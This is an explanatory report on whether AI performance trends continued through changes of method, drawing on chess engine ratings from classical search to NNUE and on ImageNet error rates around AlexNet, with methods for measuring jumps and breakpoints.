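# Did AI performance trends hold when the methods behind them changed?

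## What does it mean for a performance trend to survive a change of method?

Researchers usually track progress in artificial intelligence by the best result on a fixed test, such as the rating of the strongest chess program or the lowest error rate in labelling photographs. These records often fall close to a straight line when plotted against time, and forecasters extend the line to estimate what machines will do in a few years. These trends tend to outlast the techniques behind them. Chess programs once judged positions with handwritten formulas, but the best ones now use neural networks, which learn from examples. Image recognition, the board game Go and language models have each gone through a similar change of method.

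If trends tend to continue when one method replaces another, a forecaster can extend a trend without knowing which technique comes next. Otherwise, the forecast is reliable only while the current method remains in use. It is hard to tell whether a particular trend continued, because it can hold in one sense and fail in another, and the standard tests sometimes give conflicting results.

### Frontier series

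A frontier series lists, in order of date, only the results that were the best known on a measure when they appeared. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, calls these results "SOTA on release", where SOTA means "state of the art". The group also maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability estimated from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 on that index in November 2025 but is not in the frontier series, because Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.06 six days earlier.

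A series of record scores is an aggregate. The 13 records Epoch AI lists for September 2024 to June 2026 came from three rival companies, and the series includes only their scores and dates, not how a company reached its score or what the attempt cost. It also leaves out results below the record, so a new technique can improve quickly for years without appearing in the series until it takes the lead.

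The way data are compiled can affect a trend's slope. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the best program at the end of each year, while Epoch AI uses every record on the day of release. When companies release models more often, the second approach adds more points for that period, which can make progress look faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data for its 2026 report in four ways, one of which fills in a value for every day between records, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

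Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined machine-learning benchmarks into one Aggregate State of the Art index and found that it, like many other measures, grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods. Combining benchmarks may account for some of that steadiness, because a jump on one benchmark among many barely moves the combined figure.

### Replacing a technique and refining it

A change of method here means that a new technique replaces the dominant one behind the best results. Most improvements are not of that kind. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws this distinction in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Developers constantly find ways to get the same result with less computing, which he calls "shifting the curve". For example, an idea that doubles efficiency lets them reach 40% on some coding task for $5 million instead of $10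 million. By his account, every leading company frequently finds small gains of this sort (around 1.2 times) and occasionally finds very large ones (around 10 times).

"Shifting the paradigm" is rarer, and happens when developers change what they scale up or add a new kind of scaling. In his example, companies from 2020 to 2023 mainly scaled pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from the internet. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning as well, rewarding models for working through problems at length before answering. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

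The example also shows a weakness in the distinction. A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary pretrained model, so the new technique was added to the old one rather than replacing it. Epoch AI also points out that, within the same few months, companies began to use more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Any of these could explain a change in the trend at that time.

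An analyst also has to date a change of method from the history of the technique, independently of the trend line. Anyone who first finds a bend in the line and then looks for a technique to explain it will nearly always find one.

### Four outcomes

After the date of the change, a frontier series can continue, jump, change slope or saturate. The first three are easiest to see in older technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, measured 38 historical trends, most of them chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps.

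A performance trend can continue through a change of method. Transatlantic cables were copper before 1980 and optical fibre afterwards, but AI Impacts found no point between 1956 and 2018 at which total capacity was more than ten years ahead of its trend.

When the method changes, performance can make a level jump, a one-off gain above what the earlier trend predicted. The first nuclear weapons released so much more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives that reaching the same level at the old rate of progress would have taken about 7,000 years.

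A trend's slope can change when the method does. Land speed records had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour per year, but shortly after the first jet-propelled car, they were rising by 164 miles per hour per year. Yet no individual car was as much as ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records.

The second and third outcomes can also occur together, as they did in 1987. One new material raised the highest known superconducting temperature to a level that the earlier trend would have reached 140 years later, and the yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees.

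A one-time jump in a score and a change in its slope cause very different forecasting errors. If a score has been rising by two points a year, a ten-point jump with no change in slope brings every later milestone forward by five years. If the slope triples instead, a milestone 60 points away arrives in ten years instead of thirty, and the error grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

A benchmark saturates when the best systems approach its maximum score of 100%. The trend line then flattens whether or not the systems are still improving, so saturation reflects the measure more than the technology. Epoch AI estimates that an AI benchmark usually lasts one to three years, which is why people build indices that link many benchmarks together. If the line flattens well below the maximum, that counts as a change of slope.

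### Measuring a jump in years

There is no direct way to compare a gain of 100 rating points in chess with a fall of nine percentage points in labelling errors. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gets around this by converting every jump into time:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last record

In the group's own example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the trend had been gaining two units a year. A new development then reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years. By this measure, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress in one step has a jump of zero years.

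AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it exceeds ten years of progress at the previous pace. It calls such a jump "substantial", or "large" if it reaches a hundred years, so the 95-year example falls just short of large. Ten years is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. On the ECI, the record rose by 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the pace before reasoning models at six points a year, so the entire rise is worth about six years of progress, and no single step in it could have reached ten.

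Calculating the earlier yearly gain in the formula takes judgment. AI Impacts uses the average gain between the first and last points of whatever stretch its researcher judges to be the current trend, and starts a new, faster trend only at the third point. The researcher also decides whether the trend is straight, exponential or something else, which can change the result. For example, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of ten to a hundred years between 1637 and 1876 when measured against a straight or exponential trend, but none when measured against a hyperbola, a steeper kind of curve. For this reason, AI Impacts adds the label "robust" to jumps that clearly depart from a well-formed trend. Of the 88 substantial jumps in its collection, 20 have this label.

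The ten-year standard can miss a faster trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in ten successive years were 99, 103, 105, 105, 108, 115, 119, 125, 133 and 138, and that a new method took over after the fifth year. Measured in years of earlier progress, the biggest jump comes in year six. The record had risen by nine points over the previous four years, or 2.25 a year, so that year's seven-point gain equals 3.1 years of progress, or 2.1 after subtracting the year that passed. No jump meets the ten-year standard, even though the record rose by 30 points in the last five years after rising by nine in the first four.

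### Fitting a line with a bend

To look for a change of slope, analysts fit a line in two parts that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b; afterwards the slope is b + c. A computer tries many values of τ, finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between line and data for each one, and keeps the τ with the smallest sum. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted this line to 17 record-setting models out of 149, trying 5,000 dates and leaving out the first and last tenth of the period, where a few points could determine the result.

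The bent line will always fit at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. A better fit is thus no evidence of a bend. Something has to charge for the extra freedom, and the usual charge is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

In this formula, n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared gaps and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. The first term shrinks as the fit improves, and the second adds ln(n) for every parameter. The date of the break counts as a parameter. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) makes this explicit and uses the criterion to choose among lines of one to six segments. A straight line therefore has two parameters and a line with one bend has four. With ten data points, the bent line must reduce RSS by at least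 37% to get the better score.

The invented series passes this test easily. The best straight line rises by 4.3 points a year, and its squared gaps total 90.4, for a BIC of 26.6. The best bent line rises by two points a year up to year five and by six a year after that. Its squared gaps total 8.0, for a BIC of 7.0. The same series failed the jump test, which is consistent with this result because growth can speed up without any single year standing out.

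The criterion can only rank the curves chosen for comparison. A parabola, a smooth upward curve with three parameters, scores 10.7 on the same ten numbers, close behind the bent line. So the evidence is strong that progress sped up, but much weaker that it did so at one particular moment. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges the same limitation in its own search for accelerations, which assumes a single breakpoint where the real change may be gradual. Even when a break is likely, its date can be uncertain. For the 17 record-setting models, Epoch AI's best estimate was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

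A line whose two parts must meet also cannot represent a jump in level that leaves the slope unchanged. Epoch AI's 2026 report adds two separate lines to its candidates, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which can differ in both height and slope. It also uses a different test, fitting each candidate to the early part of the record and measuring how far it misses the results of the following six months. That test is arguably more relevant to forecasting.

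Disagreements of this kind also occur in real data. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, scored the same models on two related measures and searched each trend for a break. One measure showed a clear break on 11 December 2025. The most likely date on the other measure was the same, but the signal was weak. Chance alone would produce one as strong about 12% of the time, and the study kept a single trend line for that measure.

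### Why a short record settles little

Any two points lie on a straight line, so two early results give a rate of progress but don't show how reliable it is. In the invented series, the average yearly gain was four points when calculated from the first two results, three from the first three, and two from the first four. The seven-point rise in year six equals less than two years of progress at the first rate and three and a half years at the last.

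With too little data after the change, a jump in level can't be distinguished from a new slope. The year-six score of 115 was five points above the line through the first five years. That one result fitted both explanations equally well, and only scores from later years could show which was right.

For these reasons, analysts set minimum requirements, though low ones. AI Impacts will not score a record with fewer than two predecessors, and *TasteVal* considers only breaks with at least three models on each side. The main image recognition contest was only two years old when deep neural networks arrived, and AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The jump is equivalent to three, four or six years of progress, depending on how the error rate is expressed. Finding no break in a record this short is very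 weak evidence that the trend held, because a test would be unlikely to detect a break with so little data.

### Elo ratings

Chess and Go have no natural unit of ability, so both rely on a scale that infers strength from results. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, set out the system that bears his name. He was a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, and he wanted differences in rating to convert into scoring probabilities. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that the American federation uses today:

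expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a win scores one, a draw a half and a loss zero. If a player rated 2700 faces one rated 2600, d is 100 and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the stronger player's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 0.64. Over a hundred games, that player should score about 64 points. A rating lead of 400 gives an expected score of 0.91.

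If the best program's rating on this scale rises in a straight line by 50 points a year, each year's best program should score about 57% against the previous year's and 91% against the one from eight years earlier. The scale itself has no maximum, unlike a test marked out of 100.

Elo notes that chess ratings, unlike temperature scales, have no fixed points such as the melting point of ice. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone on a list would change no prediction. A rating therefore measures strength relative to a pool of players who have met one another, directly or through common opponents, and the same number on two lists can mean different things. To place newcomers who already hold a rating from the World Chess Federation (FIDE), Glickman and Doan have to convert it. A FIDE rating of 1600 becomes about 1434 on the American scale, while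 one of 2500 becomes 2570. Even the size of a point differs, since below 2000 each FIDE point is worth about 1.57 American ones. Joining an older list of chess programs to a newer one without such a conversion can produce a jump or a bend where the lists meet that has nothing to do with how the programs play.

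## Did chess ratings stay on trend as search engines improved and neural evaluation took over?

Computer chess has one of the longest performance records in artificial intelligence. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 at the end of 2023, when the list closed. For most of that time, the leading programs all worked in the same basic way. Neural networks then arrived in two stages, with DeepMind's AlphaZero in 2017 and a new version of Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, in 2020.

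### How a classical engine works

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* divides a chess program, or engine, into three parts: one represents the board and generates legal moves, another evaluates positions, and the third searches ahead.

In a classical engine, the evaluation is a formula written by people that turns a position into a number, usually in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop typically counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000. The formula adds points for pieces that can move freely or a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, and subtracts points for isolated pawns or an exposed king. Programmers choose these features themselves, but they now set the weights by playing huge numbers of test games.

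The formula takes little account of what will happen next, so the engine also has to look ahead. It tries every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to a certain depth, and evaluates the positions it reaches. It then works backwards from those evaluations, assuming each player will choose the best move available. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 per position, looking eight half-moves ahead (four for each player) means examining about 2.3 trillion sequences.

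Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with far less work. Suppose the engine has found that its first candidate move is worth 3 points against the best defence. The first reply it examines to a second candidate brings that move's value down to 2. The opponent can choose that reply, so the second candidate cannot be worth more than 2, and the engine drops it without examining any other replies. If the engine always tried the best moves first, it would need to examine only a few million of the 2.3 trillion sequences.

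Programmers later added shortcuts that give up the guarantee of a correct answer. With "late move reductions", the engine searches unpromising moves less deeply. With "null moves", it skips its own turn, and if it is still clearly winning after the opponent has moved twice in a row, it stops searching that line. Regan credits these two ideas with much of the gain from software. Alpha-beta search alone leaves about six moves to search at each step on average, and the shortcuts bring this below two. Stockfish's developers estimate about 1.5 for version 15.1 in deep searches. The engine can take longer to find a short checkmate, but it searches much further ahead.

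These were refinements and not changes of method, because the engines kept both the handwritten evaluation and alpha-beta search.

### Fifty points a year

SSDF played thousands of games between programs at tournament speed on standard machines. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found fairly smooth progress of 50 Elo points a year in SSDF's ratings between 1985 and 2007. Other sources give a similar rate for earlier decades. In 1994, L. Stephen Coles calculated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960.

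An SSDF rating applies to a program running on a particular machine. The top-rated program ran on a 4 MHz processor in 1984 and a 1,200 MHz one in 2007. Some of the gain of 50 points a year therefore came from faster computers, which let an engine search more deeply in the same time.

It is hard to say how much of the rise in chess ratings came from faster hardware. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other to isolate the effect of speed. Each additional half-move of search was worth around 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, but less above that. Levy and Newborn estimated that one more half-move required a sixfold increase in speed. They also attributed the whole rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989 to deeper search, which Grace finds implausible because it would mean that software had hardly improved. She concludes that hardware may account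 for about half of all progress, but calls the estimates very noisy. This is consistent with a rule of thumb from chess programming forums that doubling processor speed adds 60 points. If speeds doubled every two years, hardware would add 30 points a year.

Chess software was improving quickly by the 2000s. Regan describes a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. By the 60-point rule, the older engine's speed advantage was worth about 340 points. Software improvements over those ten years must have added more than that, which suggests a gain of at least 34 points a year.

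Regan also checked the trend without using game results. He used a strong engine to evaluate the moves other programs played, then converted the accuracy of those moves into a rating. By this measure, Belle played at 2180 in a 1983 tournament, Deep Blue at 2850 in its 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Hydra at 3160 in a 2005 match. That is about 45 points a year between Belle and Hydra, although the ratings have margins of error of 115 to 300 points. The later programs in his table are rated around 3000, but his method becomes less able to distinguish differences in strength at about that level, so it cannot show whether progress had slowed.

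### The jump of 2008

SSDF's top rating rose from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later. AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend from 1984 to 2018 and found that this rise was a four-year discontinuity. The average gain up to 2007 had been 57 points a year, so the 303-point rise was equal to 5.3 years of progress, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that passed.

AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress, which rules out only very large jumps. On this list, a jump that size would be a rise of more than 620 points in a single year, enough for the new leader to score 97% against the old one.

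The cause of the 2008 jump is uncertain because a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the same time as SSDF began testing on a much faster computer with four processor cores. To separate the two effects, Grace looked at the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), which kept their hardware and still recorded huge jumps when the new Rybka appeared. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which SSDF's jump exceeded those on the other lists. Subtracting those 120 points leaves about 180 for better software, or around two years of progress beyond the trend.

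The other lists also had problems, which weakens Grace's comparison. All the top engines on CEGT lost around 200 points at the same time in 2012, which suggests that the organisers had changed their calculations. Grace thinks the 2008 jump reflected something real, even though the CEGT drop seems to cancel it, because the jump appeared on three separate lists at about the same time.

The largest jump in the SSDF record was Rybka's. Rybka was a classical engine, so the jump did not come from a change of method, though anyone looking at the ratings alone could easily have thought that it did.

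The lead over the trend did not last either. Grace, writing in 2013, saw no progress after Rybka 3, and SSDF's top rating that year was 3241, only three points higher than in 2008. Extending the earlier trend of 50 points a year from 2007 gives 3237 for 2013, so the lead had shrunk to four points. The top rating then began to rise again and reached 3502 in 2018, compared with 3489 on the same trend line.

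SSDF's testing conditions help explain this pattern. Its leading programs ran on one type of computer from 2001 to 2007 and on another from 2008 to 2016, so years of hardware improvement appeared in the ratings all at once. Better testing probably contributed to the recovery after 2013. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change with Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games on volunteers' computers. In *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, Laskos compares Stockfish's pace in those years to the progress from the first Rybka to the third.

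### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero replaced both main parts of the classical engine, the evaluation and the search. It learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its large neural network estimates how likely each side is to win and which moves deserve attention. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta, extending the most promising lines a little at a time and examining far fewer positions. Volunteers then built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same principles. Networks of this size are slow on ordinary processors, so these engines need graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips.

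In an essay for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Edward Felten put AlphaZero's rating at perhaps 3500 and Stockfish's at around 3400. That lead of roughly 100 points equals about two years of progress at the historical rate.

The estimate is rough, partly because there is no agreed way to compare an engine running on an ordinary processor with one running on GPUs. A contributor to *NNUE one year retrospective* (Birchfield) recalls heated discussions about AlphaZero's match with Stockfish and about Leela's hardware advantage. If the new engine has much more computing power, some of its lead comes from the hardware rather than the change of method.

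AlphaZero never appeared on the SSDF list. AI Impacts' series ends in 2018, when all the leaders were still classical engines, so its finding of steady progress is not evidence about neural networks. Leela, running on a graphics card, first finished a year at the top in 2022 with a rating of 3581, three points above the previous year's leader. The first complete replacement of the classical design thus produced no visible jump in the top SSDF rating, although by then Stockfish was also using a neural network.

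The two designs have since remained close in strength. In November 2025, *AI Rating List* (Schröder, 2025) reported a 3,000-game match in which Leela scored 52.8% against Stockfish 17.1, a lead of about 20 rating points. More than 2,100 of the games were draws.

### A small network inside the old search

The second stage changed only the evaluation, which now used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The network's inputs are basic facts about the position, and a typical move changes only a few of them, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. Programmers first used the technique in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

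Stockfish adopted NNUE on 6 August 2020 and kept its alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions, using evaluations from moderately deep searches. The network could then estimate without a search what had previously required one. It was slower than the handwritten formula. The new version examined about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but it was still much stronger.

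The announcement reports games the developers ran between Stockfish with the network and Stockfish with the classical evaluation, on equal hardware, which measure the effect of the change in method unusually cleanly. In 60,000 very fast games on a single processor thread, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63% and a lead of 92.8 Elo points, give or take 2.1. In a second test of 40,000 games, with twice as much time and eight threads, the lead was 89.5 points.

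From 1984 to 2019 the top SSDF rating rose by 54 points a year, so a lead of 93 points equals 1.7 years of earlier progress. The two versions were available on the same day, so there is no elapsed time to subtract. Stockfish's developers later estimated that their engine had gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, and at that rate the lead would equal only 1.2 years. A participant in a forum thread on an early test, *SPCC*, thought classical Stockfish would need about three years to make up a gap of 112 points. At that pace, 93 points would take two and a half years.

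By any of these measures, NNUE brought a modest jump in ratings, about half the size of the 2008 jump even after Grace's correction for hardware.

The first test understated the new method's effect, because the networks kept improving. The Chessprogramming wiki records that in August 2020 Yu Nasu, who invented NNUE, suggested techniques from shogi that might add another 100 to 200 points. For a time Stockfish used both kinds of evaluation. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a change that month that brought back the classical formula for positions where one side had much more material, for a gain of 20 points. The developers removed the classical evaluation in August 2023, and *SF wiki exploration* quotes their estimate that it was about 250 points weaker. The gap had grown by nearly 160 points in three years. The new method doesn't account for all of that growth, because developers would have kept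 improving the handwritten formula if they had still relied on it.

AlphaZero's approach also contributed to Stockfish indirectly, through Leela. The network in Stockfish 14 was trained partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the developers could draw on more than 100 billion such positions.

### One improvement, several ratings

The jump is much harder to find on the public rating lists. Doggers (2020), in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported the developers' estimate that Stockfish 12, the first official release with NNUE, was 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11. That gain includes other improvements made between the two versions. Schröder (2021), in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, compared the two versions on the CCRL, CEGT and GRL lists.

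| Comparison | Gain in Elo points | Years of earlier progress, at 54 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's test of NNUE alone | 93 | 1.7 |
| Developers' estimate, Stockfish 11 to 12 | 130 | 2.4 |
| GRL, Stockfish 11 to 12 | 116 | 2.1 |
| CEGT, Stockfish 11 to 12 | 95 | 1.8 |
| CCRL, Stockfish 11 to 12 | 43 | 0.8 |
| SSDF, leader of 2019 to leader of 2020 | 44 | 0.8 |

SSDF and CCRL ratings appear to have changed about as much when engines adopted neural evaluation as in an ordinary year. One participant in Schröder's discussion found it "very weird" that CCRL's ratings showed no jump and rose almost in a straight line.

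Part of the explanation is statistical. CCRL calculates its ratings with BayesElo, while CEGT and GRL use Ordo, which follows the standard Elo formula. Larry Kaufman, who works on the engine Komodo, explained in Schröder's thread that BayesElo compresses the rating gaps between engines, and that the compression grows as more games end in draws. He thought the effect had been around 10% a few years earlier but might now be cutting some gains in half. Schröder found in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* that the top rating had risen since 2006 by 585 points on CCRL but by 778 on CEGT, which over 15 years is 39 and about 52 points a year.

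Draws also shrink rating gaps under the standard formula. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scored 58.5%, a lead of only 60 points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390. Leading engines of 2015 and early 2016 drew 48 to 60% of their games, according to figures in Carl's *CCRL draw percentage?*. In the May 2026 Blitz list from CCRL (2026), the ten highest-rated engines drew between 75% and 90% of their games, and 41 engines were within 100 points of the top.

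On the other hand, the lists may overstate progress. Most engines on them have similar designs, so a new version may gain points by exploiting weaknesses they share. Kaufman tested this by having Leela play engines rated from about 2000 up to the latest Stockfish. The rating differences between those engines were about a third smaller than on the normal lists. He concluded that the progress was real but overstated.

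### The ceiling

Chess ratings probably have a ceiling, even though the Elo formula doesn't set one. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, an engine that rarely makes a mistake can draw many of its games even against a perfect opponent, which limits how far that opponent's rating can exceed the engine's.

Felten's essay for Princeton CITP gives a simple version of the argument, based on Regan's research. Suppose an engine chooses a wrong move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves. It then makes a mistake in about half its games. In the other half, it plays as well as a perfect opponent and should earn half the points, so it should score at least 25% overall. Under the Elo formula, a 25% score corresponds to a deficit of just under 200 points, so no player could be rated more than 200 points above the engine.

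Felten cited an estimate from Regan's work that perfect play would rate about 3600. With AlphaZero near 3500 and progress at about 50 points a year, he expected ratings to level off within a few years. The top SSDF rating did level off, reaching 3573 in 2020 and then gaining only 13 points in three years.

The match between 3600 and SSDF's final 3586 may be partly luck, because a ceiling applies only to one rating list and one form of the game. In *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday*, teaching notes from the University at Buffalo, Regan (2025) supposes that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against any opponent and derives a ceiling in the 3800s. He considers anything from 3500 to 4000 reasonable, and warns that his data are reliable only up to about 3100. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues for a limit of around 4000. Yet in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September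 2026)*, Banks (2026) reports a rating of 4101 for the engine Reckless at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions.

### From 2020 to 2026

SSDF's closure ended the oldest series. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) relies on the same ratings and also stops in 2023. CCRL is still active and adjusts its time limits to a fixed processor, which removes most of the effect of faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 14 led the CCRL Blitz list with 3745 soon after its release in 2021. In May 2026 the leader was Stockfish 17.1 with 3792, a rise of about ten points a year. The organisers recalculate the list regularly, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

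The developers' own tests show much faster progress. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over the previous major version, Stockfish 17 up to 46, Stockfish 18 up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, up to 44. These gains total at most 186 points since the release of Stockfish 15 in April 2022, or 42 a year.

The choice of opening positions probably explains much of the disagreement. From a balanced position, two strong engines nearly always draw. Testers can avoid this by starting from positions where one side already has a clear advantage and having each engine play both sides. On Stefan Pohl's list, which uses this method, only 39% of such paired games end level. The independent tester SCCT (2026) used more conventional openings and found Stockfish 18 three points ahead of Stockfish 17, with 73% of games drawn. Stockfish's developers had measured a gain of up to 46 points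 between the two versions.

The flattening since 2020 is therefore mostly saturation. Engines may have few points left to win in ordinary chess from the usual starting position. The flattening began soon after NNUE arrived, but there is little reason to think NNUE caused it, since engines with neural networks still beat their predecessors whenever the test leaves room for improvement.

It is less clear whether the rate of progress has changed. The recent gain of 42 points a year is slightly below the historical 50 to 57, but it excludes gains from hardware because the developers compare both versions on the same machine. The SSDF trend includes those gains. If software supplied half of the earlier trend, as Grace estimated, it added about 25 to 30 points a year. The CEGT ratings suggest a faster pace of 52 points a year between 2006 and 2021, a period that includes the arrival of NNUE. The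 recent rate falls between these two figures, so there is no sign of a lasting speed-up or slowdown.

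## Did image recognition error stay on trend when deep networks arrived, and when their design later changed?

Image recognition had only two years of contest results when a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, whereas chess had decades of ratings when neural networks took over. The short record makes it harder to tell whether AlexNet's error rate was on trend. The years after 2012 are easier to judge, and they include several changes in how researchers designed and trained these networks.

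### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers checked and sorted into about 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, its creators ran an annual contest on part of it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). Teams trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used the programs to label at least 100,000 new photographs.

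Each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several things. If a photograph shows a strawberry next to an apple, a program could correctly name the apple and still be marked wrong because the label is "strawberry". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the contest therefore let programs name up to five categories per photograph. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Top-1 error, a stricter measure, counts only the program's first guess.

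The test changed slightly in the early years. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, mostly because objects in them were hard to locate, and another 90 in 2012, when they added more dog breeds. The categories then stayed the same.

### From hand-designed features to learned ones

The programs that won in 2010 and 2011 first described thousands of small patches of the photograph using formulas that researchers had designed. One popular formula, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch. The programs then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers. Finally, a linear classifier scored each category by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The programs used the labelled photographs mainly to set these weights.

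AlexNet learned all the stages together, starting from the colour values of the pixels. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, each of which detects one pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine simple patterns into more complex ones. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million adjustable parameters in total (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper). Smaller convolutional networks had existed for decades, but now ImageNet had enough labelled photographs, and graphics processors were fast enough, to train one this large.

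Some sources give AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 contest as 16.4% and others as 15.3%, because the team submitted more than one entry. The 16.4% entry used only the contest's training photographs, while the 15.3% entry also used photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. The right figure for a trend is 16.4%, because the other winners in the series also used only the supplied data.

The change in categories does not explain AlexNet's success. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also tested their network on the 2010 contest data, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

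### Eight winning results

The table's figures for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, those for 2015 from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and those for the last two years from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
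| 2011 | XRCE, hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% |

Every winner from 2012 onwards was a convolutional network or a combination of several. The last column shows each year's fall in error as a share of the previous year's error. By that measure, the improvements in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's.

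### How far ahead of the trend was AlexNet?

AI Impacts put AlexNet three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, short of its ten-year standard. The calculation is simple enough to repeat. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet then reduced it by 9.4 points in one year:

9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years

A straight line is a poor model for an error rate because the last few mistakes are usually harder to remove than the first few. At 2.4 points a year, error would have reached zero before 2022. AI Impacts therefore preferred two other scales. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage falls in error, the jump equals 4.1 years of progress. On a scale of 1 ÷ error, it equals 5.7 years. Using the 15.3% entry would raise the linear, logarithmic and inverse results to 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

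All these figures depend on one earlier interval. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.4% instead of 25.8%, the earlier gain would have been only 0.8 points a year, and AlexNet would have been more than ten years ahead even on the raw scale.

Other entries in the contest give a rough idea of the uncertainty. In 2012 the best program with hand-designed features, from a team at the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%. Two others had errors of 27.0% and 27.1%. The older methods had therefore made no visible progress since 2011, and had improved by an average of one percentage point a year since 2010. AlexNet beat the Tokyo entry by 9.8 points, which is 9.8 years of progress at that pace.

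A much faster pace is also defensible. XRCE, the Xerox team that won in 2011, had cut its own error from 33.6% to 25.8% in a year. If the whole field could have kept up that rate, AlexNet was barely ahead of the trend.

| Basis for the earlier trend | Raw error | Log of error | Inverse of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners, 2010 to 2011 | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
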